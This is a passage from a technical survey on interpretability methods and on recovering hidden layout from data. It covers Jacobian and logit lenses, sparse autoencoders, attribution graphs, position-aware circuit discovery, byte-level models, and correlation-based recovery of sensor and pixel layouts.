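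The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, builds its map by measuring how small changes at a layer affect the output and averaging the results over many texts. Zahedi and colleagues compared the J-lens and logit lens directions for each word. The average cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.06 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 20 and 0.79 at layer 33. The architecture alone doesn't align the middle of this model with its vocabulary, but researchers can learn a useful alignment from ordinary text. This counts against the no-recovery premise for this tool.

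Sparse autoencoders depend even less on the sequence. *DLM-Scope* (2026) describes the usual data preparation, which flattens an array of B texts, T positions and d channels into a list of B × T vectors. Eight texts of 2,048 tokens become 16,384 training examples, and their order doesn't affect what the autoencoder can learn from them.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an experiment that averaged the vectors from all token positions in a conversational turn and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages. In one example, a model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest ordinary features concerned arithmetic and digits, while the autoencoder trained on averages had a feature for incorrect answers to number puzzles. A language-model judge preferred the averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. The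 averaged features were worse for picking out a turn from ten candidates, with 74% accuracy against 95% for ordinary features, because ordinary features often contain specific words. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, tested the idea on spans of 32 to 512 tokens. They sampled 1,000 features from each autoencoder and found that 34.8% tracked a stable concept, not just a phrase or punctuation mark, with averaging and 17.2% did without it. They also looked for backtracking, where a model abandons one line of reasoning for another. After they removed words that signal backtracking, such as "wait", the averaged features still detected 66% of cases, while ordinary features detected under 5%.

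Averaging over token positions thus ruins a patching experiment but improves some sparse autoencoders. Patching is used to locate a piece of information, so it requires separate positions. Separate positions mostly add detail about wording when the question is what a whole passage is doing. Averaging over spans still requires knowing which tokens belong to the same span, but their order within the span doesn't affect the average.

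### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph maps how a model produces one particular answer. Anthropic researchers introduced these graphs in 2025. The method first replaces the model's feed-forward blocks with transcoders, small networks that imitate a block's output using features that people can more easily understand. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists three kinds of node: an input token, a feature active at a particular layer and position, and a possible output token. An edge from source s to target t has the strength

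A = a_s w

where a_s is how active the source is and w is how strongly one unit of its activity pushes the target. If the source has activity 2 and w is 0.5, it contributes 1 to the target.

For a source feature and a target feature, *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) writes w as f J g. The vector f is what the source adds to the residual stream at position k, the matrix J describes how a change there reaches position k′ in the target's layer, and g is the direction to which the target responds. In models with several transcoder outputs per feature, the calculation sums these terms over the layers where the source writes. Researchers then prune the graph. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) keeps the features that account for 80% of the effect on the output and the edges that account for 95% of the edge effects.

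Position is part of each node's definition, so merging positions would change the graph. In an example from Zahedi and colleagues, a model can complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" by working out Texas and then Austin. The J-lens finds "Texas" at both the Dallas token and the last token. Replacing Texas with California at the Dallas token changes the answer to Sacramento. Across many such questions, edits at the city token could redirect the answer 92–98% of the time, but the model did not use the state or country at the answer position. Merging the positions would combine two occurrences of "Texas" with different roles into one node.

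The positions do not explain everything, though. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) notes that the method freezes attention at its values from the original run. The graph can therefore show that information moved from "Dallas" to the last token, but not why the attention heads moved it.

In the comparison below, token identity means knowing which piece of text a row came from. A stable position axis means that row 5 refers to the same place at every layer and, if a tool compares runs, in every run.

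| Tool | Token identity | Stable position axis |
|---|---|---|
| Induction-head scores | needed, to find repeats | needed, with the order known |
| Previous-token scores | not needed | needed, with the order known |
| Activation patching | useful for choosing prompts | needed, but in any order |
| Attribution graphs | needed only for labels | needed, but in any order |
| Logit lens on one vector | not needed | not needed |
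| Sparse autoencoder training | needed only to name features afterwards | not needed |

### Prompts whose tokens do not line up

Patching is straightforward when two prompts have the same number of tokens and each position has the same role in both. Researchers often choose examples that meet this condition. Zahedi and colleagues, for instance, kept only single-token words. An older method needs no second prompt because it adds random noise to the first one's input vectors. But Heimersheim and Nanda warn that its success depends heavily on the amount of noise, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends replacing tokens with similar ones instead.

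Zahedi and colleagues tested another way to do without a matching prompt. To swap "France" for "Japan", they remove the part of a vector along the J-lens direction for "France" and add a part along the direction for "Japan". For country capitals, this gave the new answer 73% of the time at the best layer, compared with 99% for copying the whole vector from a second prompt. The swap hardly ever worked for antonyms, where copying succeeded 80% of the time, because the J-lens did not identify those words at their own tokens. Copying from a matching prompt is therefore still much more reliable.

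Misalignment becomes a bigger problem when researchers combine results from hundreds of prompts to find a circuit, a small set of components and connections that carries out a task. Automatic methods score each connection by how much it affects the answer, and they usually add up the scores across positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) identified two errors this can cause. Scores with opposite signs can cancel, and many small scores can add up to a large total. Suppose one connection scores +6 at one position and −5 at another, for a total of 1. A second scores 4 at a single position, and a third scores 0.5 at each of ten positions, for a total of 5. The third ranks first, although the other two have much larger effects at particular positions.

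Haklay and colleagues measured these errors in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". When they ranked the connections with and without cancellation between positions, 17.1% of the top 1% differed. Using the same ranking method on different samples of the data changed only 3.9%. The second error, which favours connections with small effects at many positions, changed 17.5% of the top 1%, compared with 3.6% between samples.

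They then scored connections separately at each position, including the attention connections that carry information between positions. On one task, GPT-2 small had to complete "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. The position-aware circuits had orders of magnitude fewer connections than ordinary circuits and reproduced the model's answers about as well. This is direct evidence for the dependence premise, since ignoring position made the explanation much larger without making it more accurate.

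All the prompts in that task had the same length and layout. For less regular prompts, Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into spans whose roles are shared across prompts, and they call this set of spans a schema. The subject might be "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another. The method adds up the scores of the tokens in "Black Plague" and treats them as one position. For each connection between spans, it then averages the score across all the prompts.

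A language model can write the schema and apply it. Of the three models the researchers tried, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet met their standard for valid labels, and it usually succeeded within three attempts. The schemas worked better when the researchers also marked which tokens most influenced the model under study. For the war prompts, the schema made with these marks separated the first two digits of the starting year from the last two, as a human-designed schema did. The schema made without them put all four digits in one span, and its small circuits were less faithful.

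With the marks, automatic schemas led to circuits about as faithful as those from human-designed schemas, so recovering the alignment was practical for these tasks. A schema can match "war" with "Black Plague", but every prompt must contain the same spans in the same order. A schema may also suit one model better than another. On the sentences about Mary and John, automatic schemas slightly outperformed the human-designed one for Llama-3-8B, possibly because people had designed theirs around GPT-2 small.

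### Models that learn their own token boundaries

A tokenizer is an architectural prior because it splits text according to fixed rules before the text reaches the model. Some newer models instead start from bytes, the small units in which computers store text, and group them into larger units themselves. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) calls these larger units latent tokens because they exist only inside the model.

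The Byte Latent Transformer, which Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Byte Latent Transformer*, groups bytes into patches. A small byte-level language model first estimates how uncertain each next byte is, using the entropy

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where p(v) is the probability of byte value v. In the simplest version, a new patch starts wherever H exceeds a threshold. In one sentence that ends with "George R.R. Martin", the "G" forms a patch of its own, and the next patch runs from "e" to the end of the name, which is easy to predict by then. An encoder turns each patch into a vector, a large transformer processes these vectors, and a decoder turns them back into bytes. Patches average about four bytes, according to *Fast Byte Latent Transformer* (2026). With the same training computation, the design matched Llama 3 at up to 8 billion parameters.

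H-Net learns the boundaries together with the rest of the model. Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, compute a boundary score for each byte:

p_t = ½(1 − cos(q_t, k_(t−1)))

Here q_t and k_(t−1) are learned projections of the vectors for this byte and the one before it, and cos is their cosine similarity. The score is 0 if the projections point the same way and 0.5, just enough for a boundary, if they are perpendicular. Only the vectors at boundaries go on to the main network. A version with one level of grouping mostly placed its boundaries at spaces. A version with two levels often joined words into phrases like "the backbone" and "such as". When the researchers removed the spaces from a text, H-Net still often divided it between words.

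These designs keep a position axis but make its length depend on the text. Replacing "Colosseum" with "Louvre" can change how a Byte Latent Transformer divides everything that follows into patches, so the two prompts may have different numbers of rows. The rows before the change still match, because the patch boundaries in Pagnoni and colleagues' model never depend on later bytes, whereas an ordinary tokenizer can split the same opening words differently depending on what comes next. Since the model computes its boundaries explicitly, a researcher can look them up and match patches by role, much as Haklay and colleagues match spans. The logit lens needs a larger change because the large transformer's vectors pass through a decoder before they become bytes, so no single output matrix can turn them into words.

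Interpretability work on these models has often examined where the boundaries between units fall. *SOMBRERO* (2026) measures whether they fall where the next byte is hard to predict, and warns that they can be misread. If a unit starts at a space, the model has predicted that space from the previous unit, and the new unit first helps to predict the letter after it. *H-Net++* (2025), which adapts the design to languages with complex word forms, such as Persian, argues that the learned units can serve as explanations people understand.

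In the more revealing experiment, Wang, Luo and colleagues (*Byte Language Models*, 2026) trained ordinary transformers on bytes, with one row per byte and no built-in grouping into larger units. When a model with a billion parameters copied strings of English words without spaces, attention in its middle layers concentrated on a few positions near the ends of words, and the model returned to the same position while copying several successive letters. It had apparently learned to gather information about a word at its last bytes, much as models with tokenizers gather information about a phrase at its last token.

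Attention alone doesn't show that such summaries are sufficient, so Wang and colleagues also replaced the vectors in each short span of text with their average, in layers 21 to 27 of 28. A smaller byte model chose the boundaries of the spans, which were about four bytes long. The model's performance on several tasks stayed close to normal without retraining. The same averaging did much more damage in early layers, and it made a model with a tokenizer substantially worse almost wherever they tried it. The comparison with the tokenizer model may exaggerate the difference, because averaging a few ordinary tokens can merge several whole words.

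The experiment shows that a quarter of the byte model's layers can run on units larger than a byte, although the architecture supplied none. It does not prove that the model itself uses exactly the spans tested, because a separate model chose them. In text models, then, word-like structure remains without a tokenizer, and researchers can find some of it by looking at where attention concentrates.

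## Recovering the layout of unlabelled sensors from correlations

A researcher can recover the grid of a scrambled convolutional network from its zero weights, and the order of tokens in a language model from its mask. Without either clue, the data may still be enough. Neighbouring parts of a scene tend to look alike, so two sensors whose readings rise and fall together are probably close to each other. With enough readings, these correlations can reveal the sensor topology (which sensors are neighbours) without any knowledge of the wiring.

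### A robot with unidentified sensors

*Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors* (Pierce and Kuipers, 1997) simulates a robot with 29 sensors and a learning program that is given no information about what each sensor measures. Twenty-four of the sensors measure the distance to the nearest object in different directions, but one of these is broken and always returns 0.2. Another sensor gives the battery voltage, and the last four form a compass. The program picks a new random motor command every second, and after five minutes it has 3,000 readings from each sensor.

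The program compares every pair of sensors in two ways. One is the average difference between their readings at the same moment:

d₁(i, j) = (1/T) Σ_t |x_i(t) − x_j(t)|

where x_i(t) is the reading of sensor i at time t and T is the number of readings. The other measure, d₂, ignores timing and compares how often the two sensors take each value. It separates sensors of different kinds, such as a touch sensor that returns only 0 or 1 and a light sensor that returns anything in between.

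Two sensors count as similar if, on both measures, the distance between them is less than twice the distance from each one to its own closest match. The sensor facing straight ahead was similar to the two on its left and the two on its right. Sensors on opposite sides of the robot are not similar, but chains of similar sensors connect them, so the program groups any sensors joined by a chain. This put the 23 working distance sensors in one group and left the broken sensor, the battery sensor and the four compass sensors each on their own.

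The program then looks for sensor positions that match the distances d₁ within the group. Matching every distance exactly may take up to n − 1 dimensions for n sensors. Multidimensional scaling (MDS), a standard technique, finds such positions and ranks the dimensions by how much of the variation each one accounts for. The program keeps only the dimensions before the sharpest drop in importance, which here left two, and then adjusts the positions to correct the errors caused by discarding the rest. The resulting map was a ring with the sensors in the right order and a gap at the broken one. The same procedure recovered the 5 by 5 grid of light sensors in a simulated camera that moved over a photograph of the Oregon coast.

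The program needed this map to work out what its motor commands did. It used the map to identify neighbouring sensors, calculated how patterns moved across them, and inferred the effects of the commands from that motion. This method depends on layout, and it worked with a layout that the program had recovered for itself.

Because d₁ compares raw values, it can fail when sensors use different scales. Olsson, Nehaniv and Polani (2006), in *Measuring Informational Distances Between Sensors and Sensor Integration*, compared it with five other measures, using the camera of a robot dog that sat on a desk and moved its head. They shrank the images to 8 by 8 pixels and treated the red, green and blue values of each pixel as separate sensors, which made 192 sensors. One of their measures was the information metric,

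d(X, Y) = H(X|Y) + H(Y|X)

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X, in bits, that remains once Y is known. If one sensor always returns the negative of another, each determines the other and the distance is zero, although their raw values may be far apart.

Olsson and colleagues scored each map by the average error in the distance between two sensors, with the true layout scaled to a unit square. Random positions would score about 0.52. With the red sensors alone, d₁ scored 0.06, the information metric 0.07 and correlation 0.19. With all three colours, the information metric scored 0.12, correlation 0.23 and d₁ 0.32. Only the information metric placed the red, green and blue sensors of the same pixel together. The other three measures compared only how often each value occurred, as d₂ does. Their maps had no real spatial structure, which is unsurprising because sensors in opposite corners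 of an image can take the same values equally often at different times.

### The order of the pixels

Le Roux, Bengio and colleagues asked the same question about photographs in *Learning the 2-D Topology of Images* (2007). LeCun and Denker had conjectured in 1992 that the two-dimensional structure of images is a very strong prior, and that specifying it would take a huge number of bits for a learner that starts with every order of the pixels equally likely. If they were right, finding the correct order might be too hard to do in a lifetime, or even through evolution.

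A 27 by 27 image has 729 pixels, and specifying one of their possible orders takes about 5,900 bits, so guessing the right one is hopeless. But an uncompressed greyscale image of that size takes up 5,832 bits, at eight bits per pixel, so a dataset of a thousand images could easily contain enough information to identify the right order.

Le Roux and colleagues supposed that someone had shuffled the pixels of every image in the same unknown way. For each pair of pixels i and j, their algorithm computes the correlation ρ_ij between the two intensities across all the images. It then treats the correlation as if it fell with distance along a bell curve:

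|ρ_ij| = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2)

where x_i is the unknown position of pixel i. The formula uses the absolute value because strongly negative correlations also suggest that two pixels are close, for example on opposite sides of an edge. Solving for the distance gives

D_ij = √(−log |ρ_ij|)

apart from a constant factor of √2, which affects only the scale of the map.

To turn these distances into a map, the algorithm uses Isomap, a general method for finding low-dimensional structure in data. Isomap has three steps:

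1. Link each pixel to its k nearest neighbours according to D. Le Roux and colleagues used k = 4, because smaller values often left the pixels in disconnected pieces.
2. Measure the distance between any two pixels as the length of the shortest path along the links.
3. Apply MDS to these path lengths and keep the two most important dimensions.

### Five shuffled sensors

A smaller case shows how this works. Suppose five sensors sit in a line at equal spacing, and their correlations follow the formula exactly. The correlation is then 0.607 at distance 1, 0.135 at distance 2, 0.011 at distance 3 and 0.0003 at distance 4. A researcher who receives the sensors in scrambled order, labelled A to E, computes this table:

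| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.135 | 0.607 | 0.011 | 0.607 |
| **B** | 0.135 | 1 | 0.011 | 0.607 | 0.607 |
| **C** | 0.607 | 0.011 | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.135 |
| **D** | 0.011 | 0.607 | 0.0003 | 1 | 0.135 |
| **E** | 0.607 | 0.607 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 1 |

The highest correlation, 0.607, occurs for four pairs: A and C, A and E, B and E, and B and D. Linking these pairs gives the chain C–A–E–B–D. Each link has length √(−log 0.607) ≈ 0.71. We can call this length one hop, so C and D are four hops apart.

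MDS turns the hops into coordinates. For each pair it computes

M_ij = −½ (D²_ij − r_i − r_j + g)

where r_i is the average squared distance from sensor i to all five sensors (including itself) and g is the average of the r values. The squared distances from C are 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16, so r_C is 6. By symmetry r_D is also 6, and g is 4. The entry for C with itself is −½(0 − 6 − 6 + 4) = 4, and the entry for C with D is −½(16 − 6 − 6 + 4) = −4. These match the coordinates −2 for C and 2 for D, since (−2)(−2) = 4 and (−2)(2) = −4. The whole table fits if C, A, E, B and D sit at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2.

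The correlations fit equally well if the sensors sit at 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, because changing every sign leaves every product the same. The line C–A–E–B–D and its mirror image D–B–E–A–C produce identical correlations, so no amount of this kind of data can distinguish them. In two dimensions the map may also come out rotated. One piece of outside information, such as a single image of printed text, can show which way round the map should go.

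With exact correlations, the researcher could have computed the distance from C to D directly, without adding up hops. But real correlations contain sampling error, which for a value near zero is about 0.03 with 1,000 images. The correlation between C and D could easily come out as 0.03 instead of 0.0003, and the formula would then place them about 2.6 hops apart instead of four. Shrinking the error to the size of the true correlation would take roughly ten million images. An error of 0.02 in the correlation between neighbours changes the length of a hop by only about 3%, so adding up four short hops gives a much better estimate of the long distance.

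Le Roux and colleagues also found a problem with the formula itself. In real images, D increased linearly with the true distance between pixels only when the pixels were close together, while the path lengths increased nearly linearly at all distances. Of the four mapping methods they tested, plain MDS, which uses D directly at every distance, performed worst, and Isomap was the most robust.

### Photographs, digits and music

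Le Roux and colleagues tested the algorithm on NORB, a dataset of photographs of objects against cluttered backgrounds, which they shrank to 27 by 27 pixels. They rotated, mirrored and rescaled each recovered map to fit the true grid as closely as possible, and then measured how far the pixels were from their true positions (as a root mean square):

| Images used | Error in pixels |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9.25 |
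| 50 | 2.43 |
| 100 | 1.68 |
| 1,000 | 1.21 |
| 2,000 | 1.13 |

Ten images give a map little better than putting every pixel at the centre of the grid, which would give an error of about 11. A hundred are enough for a reasonable map. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 images improves the map only slightly, and the final map still misplaces a typical pixel by about one position. That is accurate enough to make a heat map legible or to average over a neighbourhood, but not to recover the original order exactly.

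Standard image software also needs a regular grid, but the recovered positions are irregular. The algorithm therefore fills each cell of a new grid with a weighted average of nearby pixels, giving much less weight to those further away. The averaging also hides small errors in the map, but it blurs the image somewhat.

MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, was harder because its border pixels hardly ever change. They all seem close to one another, even those on opposite sides of the image, which tends to fold the map onto itself. Le Roux and colleagues therefore dropped every pixel whose standard deviation was below 15% of the largest, which left about 400. The algorithm could then recover the digit images from their shuffled pixels. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers illustrated the comparison of methods with 750 MNIST images but only 250 from NORB, and attributed the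 need for more examples to the border pixels.

They also tried the algorithm on blues recordings, to see whether it would work on data other than images. Each example was a grid of 900 numbers, giving the strength of 30 frequency bands at 30 successive moments. The algorithm recovered a map of time and frequency from 2,600 examples. They judged that it performed well, but gave no error figure comparable to those for NORB.

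A counting argument helps explain why so few examples are enough. In learning theory, the number of examples needed to choose well from a finite set of candidates grows with the logarithm of the set's size. The number of possible orders of d pixels is enormous, but its natural logarithm is only about d log d − d. For the 400 MNIST pixels that vary, this is about 2,000, so a small multiple of 2,000 images should be enough to find a good order. Fewer were needed in practice, and Le Roux and colleagues suggest two reasons. Many orders are equally good for their purposes, such as mirror images and orders with a few small misplacements. The data also provide a separate score for every pair of pixels, so there are 79,800 scores for 400 pixels instead of one.

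This does not quite refute LeCun and Denker, because their learner had no preference among orders, whereas Le Roux and colleagues' algorithm prefers orders that put correlated pixels close together. That preference is a prior, but it is a far more general assumption than a particular grid, and it worked for music as well as photographs. A researcher can also make this assumption when analysing a model, whether or not the model's designers built it in. The no-recovery premise is therefore false for the layout of ordinary images, since about a thousand unlabelled examples are enough for a good approximation.

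### Conditions for recovery

Correlations can reveal a layout only if neighbouring sensors have related readings. If every pixel contained independent noise, all the correlations would be near zero and no layout would fit better than another. The correlations must also weaken with distance. In a collection of centred portraits, for example, pixels in the left and right eyes might correlate more strongly with each other than with pixels in the cheeks below them. The map would then place the eyes too close together.

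*Calibration by Correlation Using Metric Embedding from Nonmetric Similarities* (Censi and Scaramuzza, 2013) describes a way to calibrate a camera by waving it around. If the motion is random and uniform, the correlation between two pixels depends only on the angle between the directions they face. The method recovers those directions without assuming a particular formula, such as a bell curve, for how correlation weakens as the angle grows.

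The arrangement must also stay fixed from one example to the next. If someone shuffled each image differently, every pair of pixels would have the same expected correlation, and the information about their positions would be lost. The methods above also assume that the sensors have only been relabelled. Recovering the layout after their signals have been mixed is a different and harder problem.

The layout must have few dimensions, and Le Roux and colleagues told their algorithm to look for two. A program could probably have discovered this number, as Pierce and Kuipers' program did, because the first two dimensions stood out clearly for images. The surface can also be curved. In *Discovering sensor space*, Modayil (2010) recovered layouts of thousands of sensors on curved surfaces by combining a distance based on correlation with a different mapping method.

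A sensor whose reading never changes has no usable correlation with other sensors. Pierce and Kuipers' broken sensor was missing from the map for this reason, as were the border pixels of MNIST. Such sensors leave holes in the map, but they may matter little for explaining a model's behaviour, since a constant input cannot account for differences between the model's outputs.

The choice of mapping method matters too. *Sensor Map Discovery for Developing Robots* (Stober, Fishgold and Kuipers, 2009) tested six methods on six sets of robot sensors, and none was best on all of them. Error was measured after aligning each map as closely as possible with the true layout. On a 10 by 10 grid of light sensors, Isomap's error was 0.036 and plain MDS's was 0.159. On a real robot with 180 laser sensors in a half circle, MDS's error was 0.009 and Isomap's was 0.132. Isomap did worse there because it adds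 up short hops between sensors, which measures distance along the arc as if it were a straight line. It can therefore get the order of the sensors right but their shape wrong. This problem doesn't arise for a flat grid of image patches.

The method that was most accurate on the grid took 131 seconds to map a ring of 360 laser sensors, while the other five took between one and five seconds. This suggests that computing time would be negligible for the 196 patches of a vision transformer, which form only 19,110 pairs. It would be an obstacle for a camera with a million pixels, where comparing every pair directly would require about 500 billion correlations.

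Finally, the data must be varied. Stober and colleagues drove a simulated robot with 16 sonar sensors in three ways and used MDS to map the sensors from each set of data. The error was 0.20 with random movement, 0.27 with a moderately complex fixed routine and 0.51 with a simple one. They point out that a robot that has learned to move purposefully, for example by staying equally far from the walls on both sides, may produce worse data for mapping its sensors. Similarly, someone recovering a network's layout should use a broad range of inputs, not only the narrow set the network handles in a particular job.

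### Putting a recovered layout to use

One way to test a recovered layout is to give it to a method that needs one. *Kaleidoscope* (2020) did this with CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, after applying the same shuffle to the pixels of every image. The system learned a reordering that made neighbouring pixels vary smoothly, rather than computing correlations, and passed the reordered images to an ordinary convolutional network. The network classified 93.6% of images correctly, compared with 94.9% on the original photographs and 84.4% for the best method that did not learn the order. Recovering the layout with smoothness as the only guide therefore closed most of the gap between those last two figures.

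*URLOST* avoids the need for a precise map. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *URLOST*, aimed to learn from data with no known layout, and credit Le Roux and colleagues as their inspiration. They first measure the mutual information between every pair of input dimensions, which is how much knowing one reveals about the other. They then use spectral clustering to divide the dimensions into groups. This technique gives each dimension a position y_i so as to keep the sum

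Σ_ij A_ij ‖y_i − y_j‖²

as small as possible, where A_ij is the mutual information. (A further constraint stops all the positions from collapsing to one point.) Strongly related dimensions end up close together, and the algorithm groups those that are close. The groups play the part of image patches. Since the pixels within each group are still in arbitrary order, a learned layer for each group translates it into a common format. A transformer then learns by predicting hidden groups from visible ones.

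Yun and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 in two altered forms. One had shuffled pixels. The other imitated a retina, with sensors packed densely in the centre of the image and thinly at the edges, so no reordering could turn the readings into a regular grid. To score each system, they trained a linear classifier on the representation it had learned:

| Data | URLOST | SimCLR with a convolutional network |
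|---|---|---|
| Original images | not applicable | 90.7% |
| Shuffled pixels | 86.4% | 47.9% |
| Imitation retina | 85.4% | 38.0% |

The collapse of SimCLR, a widely used method for learning from unlabelled images, shows how much an ordinary convolutional network depends on a correct layout. URLOST's result on the imitation retina is more informative about the no-recovery premise than its result on shuffled pixels, because it shows that useful structure can be recovered even when the sensors never formed a regular grid.

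The same approach worked on data whose exact layout is unknown. One dataset recorded the responses of more than 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice as they looked at 2,800 images. The task was to match each response to a second response to the same image. URLOST was right 78.75% of the time, while a similar system with randomly chosen groups scored 70.6%, which was worse than using the raw responses (73.9%). On a cancer dataset based on gene activity, URLOST scored 94.9% and random groups 90.6%. Grouping related dimensions helped in both cases, though a different method without groups came close on the cancer data, at 94.15%. These results show that a network can use the recovered groups, but they don't measure whether a person would find the groups meaningful.

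The problem is harder in real eyes, because each cone cell's type is unknown as well as its position. Each cone responds to one range of wavelengths, but nothing in its signal identifies it as red, green or blue. Benson, Manning and Brainard (2014) showed in *Unsupervised Learning of Cone Spectral Classes from Natural Images* that an algorithm can use the correlations between cones to work out how many types there are and which type each cone is.

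*A Computational Framework for Modeling Emergence of Color Vision* (Kotani and Ng, 2024) went further by simulating an eye and a visual cortex together. The cortex model receives only the signals in the optic nerve and learns to predict how they will change when the eye makes a tiny movement. It decodes the signals into an internal image, shifts the image to account for the movement, and encodes it again as a predicted signal. To reduce its errors, the model has to estimate each cone's position, type and strength of connection to neighbouring cones, and it recovered all three. Simulated eyes with one, two, three or four types of cone led to colour vision with the matching number of dimensions. When Kotani and Ng removed the learning, the three-cone system could distinguish only one dimension of colour.

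This recovery relied on priors, since Kotani and Ng gave the model a two-dimensional position to estimate for each cell and built in the idea that eye movements shift the image. Still, it is evidence that correlated readings can reveal a layout when several other properties of the sensors are also unknown, if someone can specify what kinds of properties are unknown.

### What action adds

Correlations don't determine a map's scale or orientation. An agent that can move its sensors may be able to work out both by comparing the map with its movements. Olsson and colleagues note that finding the true orientation of a visual field requires knowledge of the world or of the agent's own movement.

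Stober and colleagues built a map directly from movements. They used a motorised camera and a simulated retina whose sensors were densest at the centre, and placed a single bright light in a dark room. For each sensor, the system learned the camera movement that would bring the light from that sensor to the centre, where it would excite the most sensors. If the light has to move 30 steps left and 10 up to get from a sensor to the centre, the sensor must lie 30 steps right and 10 down from the centre. The resulting map gives positions in units of camera movement, so its scale has a physical meaning. The method works only with a suitable goal, in this case maximising the retina's total activity.

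Movement can also correct distances that are wrong when estimated by adding up short steps. *Learning Geometry from Sensorimotor Experience* (Stober, Miikkulainen and Kuipers, 2011) describes an agent in a small grid world with a barrier. Two squares on opposite sides of the barrier are close together, but the agent has to walk a long way round to get from one to the other. Isomap adds up the steps of that walk, so it places the squares too far apart and cannot produce a correct two-dimensional map. The paper instead compares the sequences of actions that lead from each square to a shared goal, and treats squares with similar sequences as close. This gave a nearly correct map, though its quality depended on how well the agent had learned to reach the goal. Sequences from a random walk did not produce a reasonable map.

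These experiments mapped the places an agent can occupy, which is a different problem from mapping its sensors. A more fundamental question is how an agent could discover that space exists. In *Discovering space*, Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues (2018) developed the mathematician Henri Poincaré's answer. If an object moves left, an agent can restore its original view by moving its eye left by the same amount, but no movement will restore the view if the object changes colour. An agent can therefore learn to recognise spatial changes as the ones it can cancel by moving, without any prior concept of space.

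Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz (2019), in *Unsupervised Emergence of Egocentric Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction*, tested a related idea with a neural network. One of their simulations had a three-jointed arm with a camera at the end. The network had to predict the next image from the current image, the current joint settings and a new set of joint settings. Its training objective did not include position. The researchers then checked whether the network's internal code for the joint settings matched the camera's true position relative to the arm's fixed base.

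The result depended on whether and when the room moved. When the room stayed still, the code captured which positions were close to each other, although rooms with similar-looking areas caused some errors. When the room also moved between predictions, the code captured relative distances as well, because different joint movements produced the same change of view. When the room moved during each prediction, the network could not predict well, and in a simpler world without walls its code was arbitrary. With walls, the code still captured some of the layout, because each arm position tended to give a view of a different part of the room. The network could therefore learn some spatial information from the correlation between arm position and view alone, but it learned much more when movements had consistent effects.

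A researcher who studies a trained network can usually act on it by choosing its inputs. Suppose someone has scrambled the 196 patch rows in a vision transformer's activations. The researcher can feed the model a blank image, then change one patch and see which row changes before the first attention layer. Repeating this for every patch takes 197 inputs in total and recovers the exact order, including its orientation, without using correlations. Correlations become necessary when the researcher has only recordings of activations, or when the inputs come from sensors whose layout nobody knows.

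## Recovering structure among a network's internal channels

The main sensor experiments dealt only with relabelling, but the channels of a transformer's residual stream usually carry mixtures of signals. A researcher who wants to map a model's features the way Le Roux and colleagues mapped pixels must therefore separate the signals before arranging them.

### Correlations cannot undo a rotation

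Suppose a network holds two independent signals, s₁ and s₂. Each is zero 90% of the time and otherwise equals √10 or −√10 with equal probability, so each has a variance of 1. The network stores them rotated by 45 degrees:

u = (s₁ + s₂)/√2

v = (s₁ − s₂)/√2

The researcher has recordings of only u and v. Their covariance is half the variance of s₁ minus half the variance of s₂, which is zero, and each still has a variance of 1. The original signals have the same correlations. So does every other rotation of them, because a rotation Q turns the covariance matrix I into QIQᵀ, which is I again. A method that uses only correlations therefore can't distinguish the original signals from their rotations.

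The researcher can find the right angle by looking for the sparsest signals. The signal s₁ is nonzero 10% of the time, but u is nonzero 18.5% of the time, because it is zero only when both signals are zero or cancel out. In noisy recordings, where nothing is exactly zero, the researcher can compare average fourth powers instead. The average is 10 for s₁ and 6.5 for u, and it peaks when the axes match the original ones, so the researcher can try every angle and keep the one with the highest value. The recovered signals may be in the wrong order or have the wrong signs, but that is close to a relabelling, which is the easier problem.

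This works only if the signals are not Gaussian. Two independent Gaussian signals of equal variance form a round cloud of points that looks the same from every angle, so no statistic can find the original axes.

### Structure that survives any change of coordinates

John Wentworth's forum post *Coordinate-Free Interpretability Theory* considers much harsher scrambling than a rotation. Write a network as a sequence of states, where each layer computes x_(i+1) = f_i(x_i). Now describe every state in new coordinates, y_i = φ_i(x_i), where φ_i can be any smooth reversible function, even a switch to polar coordinates. Each layer becomes

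φ_(i+1) ∘ f_i ∘ φ_i⁻¹

which converts back to the old coordinates, applies the original layer and converts the result to the new ones. The network as a whole behaves as before. Wentworth's requirement is that an interpretability tool should find the same meaning in the same structure, whichever coordinates it receives.

Very little structure meets this requirement. Near any point, a layer behaves like its Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each input. A change of coordinates multiplies this matrix on both sides by invertible matrices, which can turn it into any other matrix of the same size and rank, so only the rank is preserved. If a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs depends only on a 22-number summary of its inputs, its Jacobian has a rank of at most 22 in every coordinate system.

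To look for structure on a larger scale, Wentworth considers functions on the values 1 to 5. If a function sends three values to one output and two to another, no relabelling can turn it into a function that sends four values to one output and one to another. In a continuous space, the size of each set of inputs isn't preserved, because a smooth change of coordinates can stretch a short interval into an infinite line. The set's topology is preserved, so if the inputs that produce zero form a closed loop in one coordinate system, they form a closed loop in all of them.

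If any change of coordinates is allowed, some choice will always make the layers sparse, so finding such coordinates reveals nothing about the network. Wentworth guesses that low-dimensional summaries would provide a bit less than half of interpretability and that topology would add a little more. Going further requires a reason to rule out some changes of coordinates.

### Where preferred coordinates might come from

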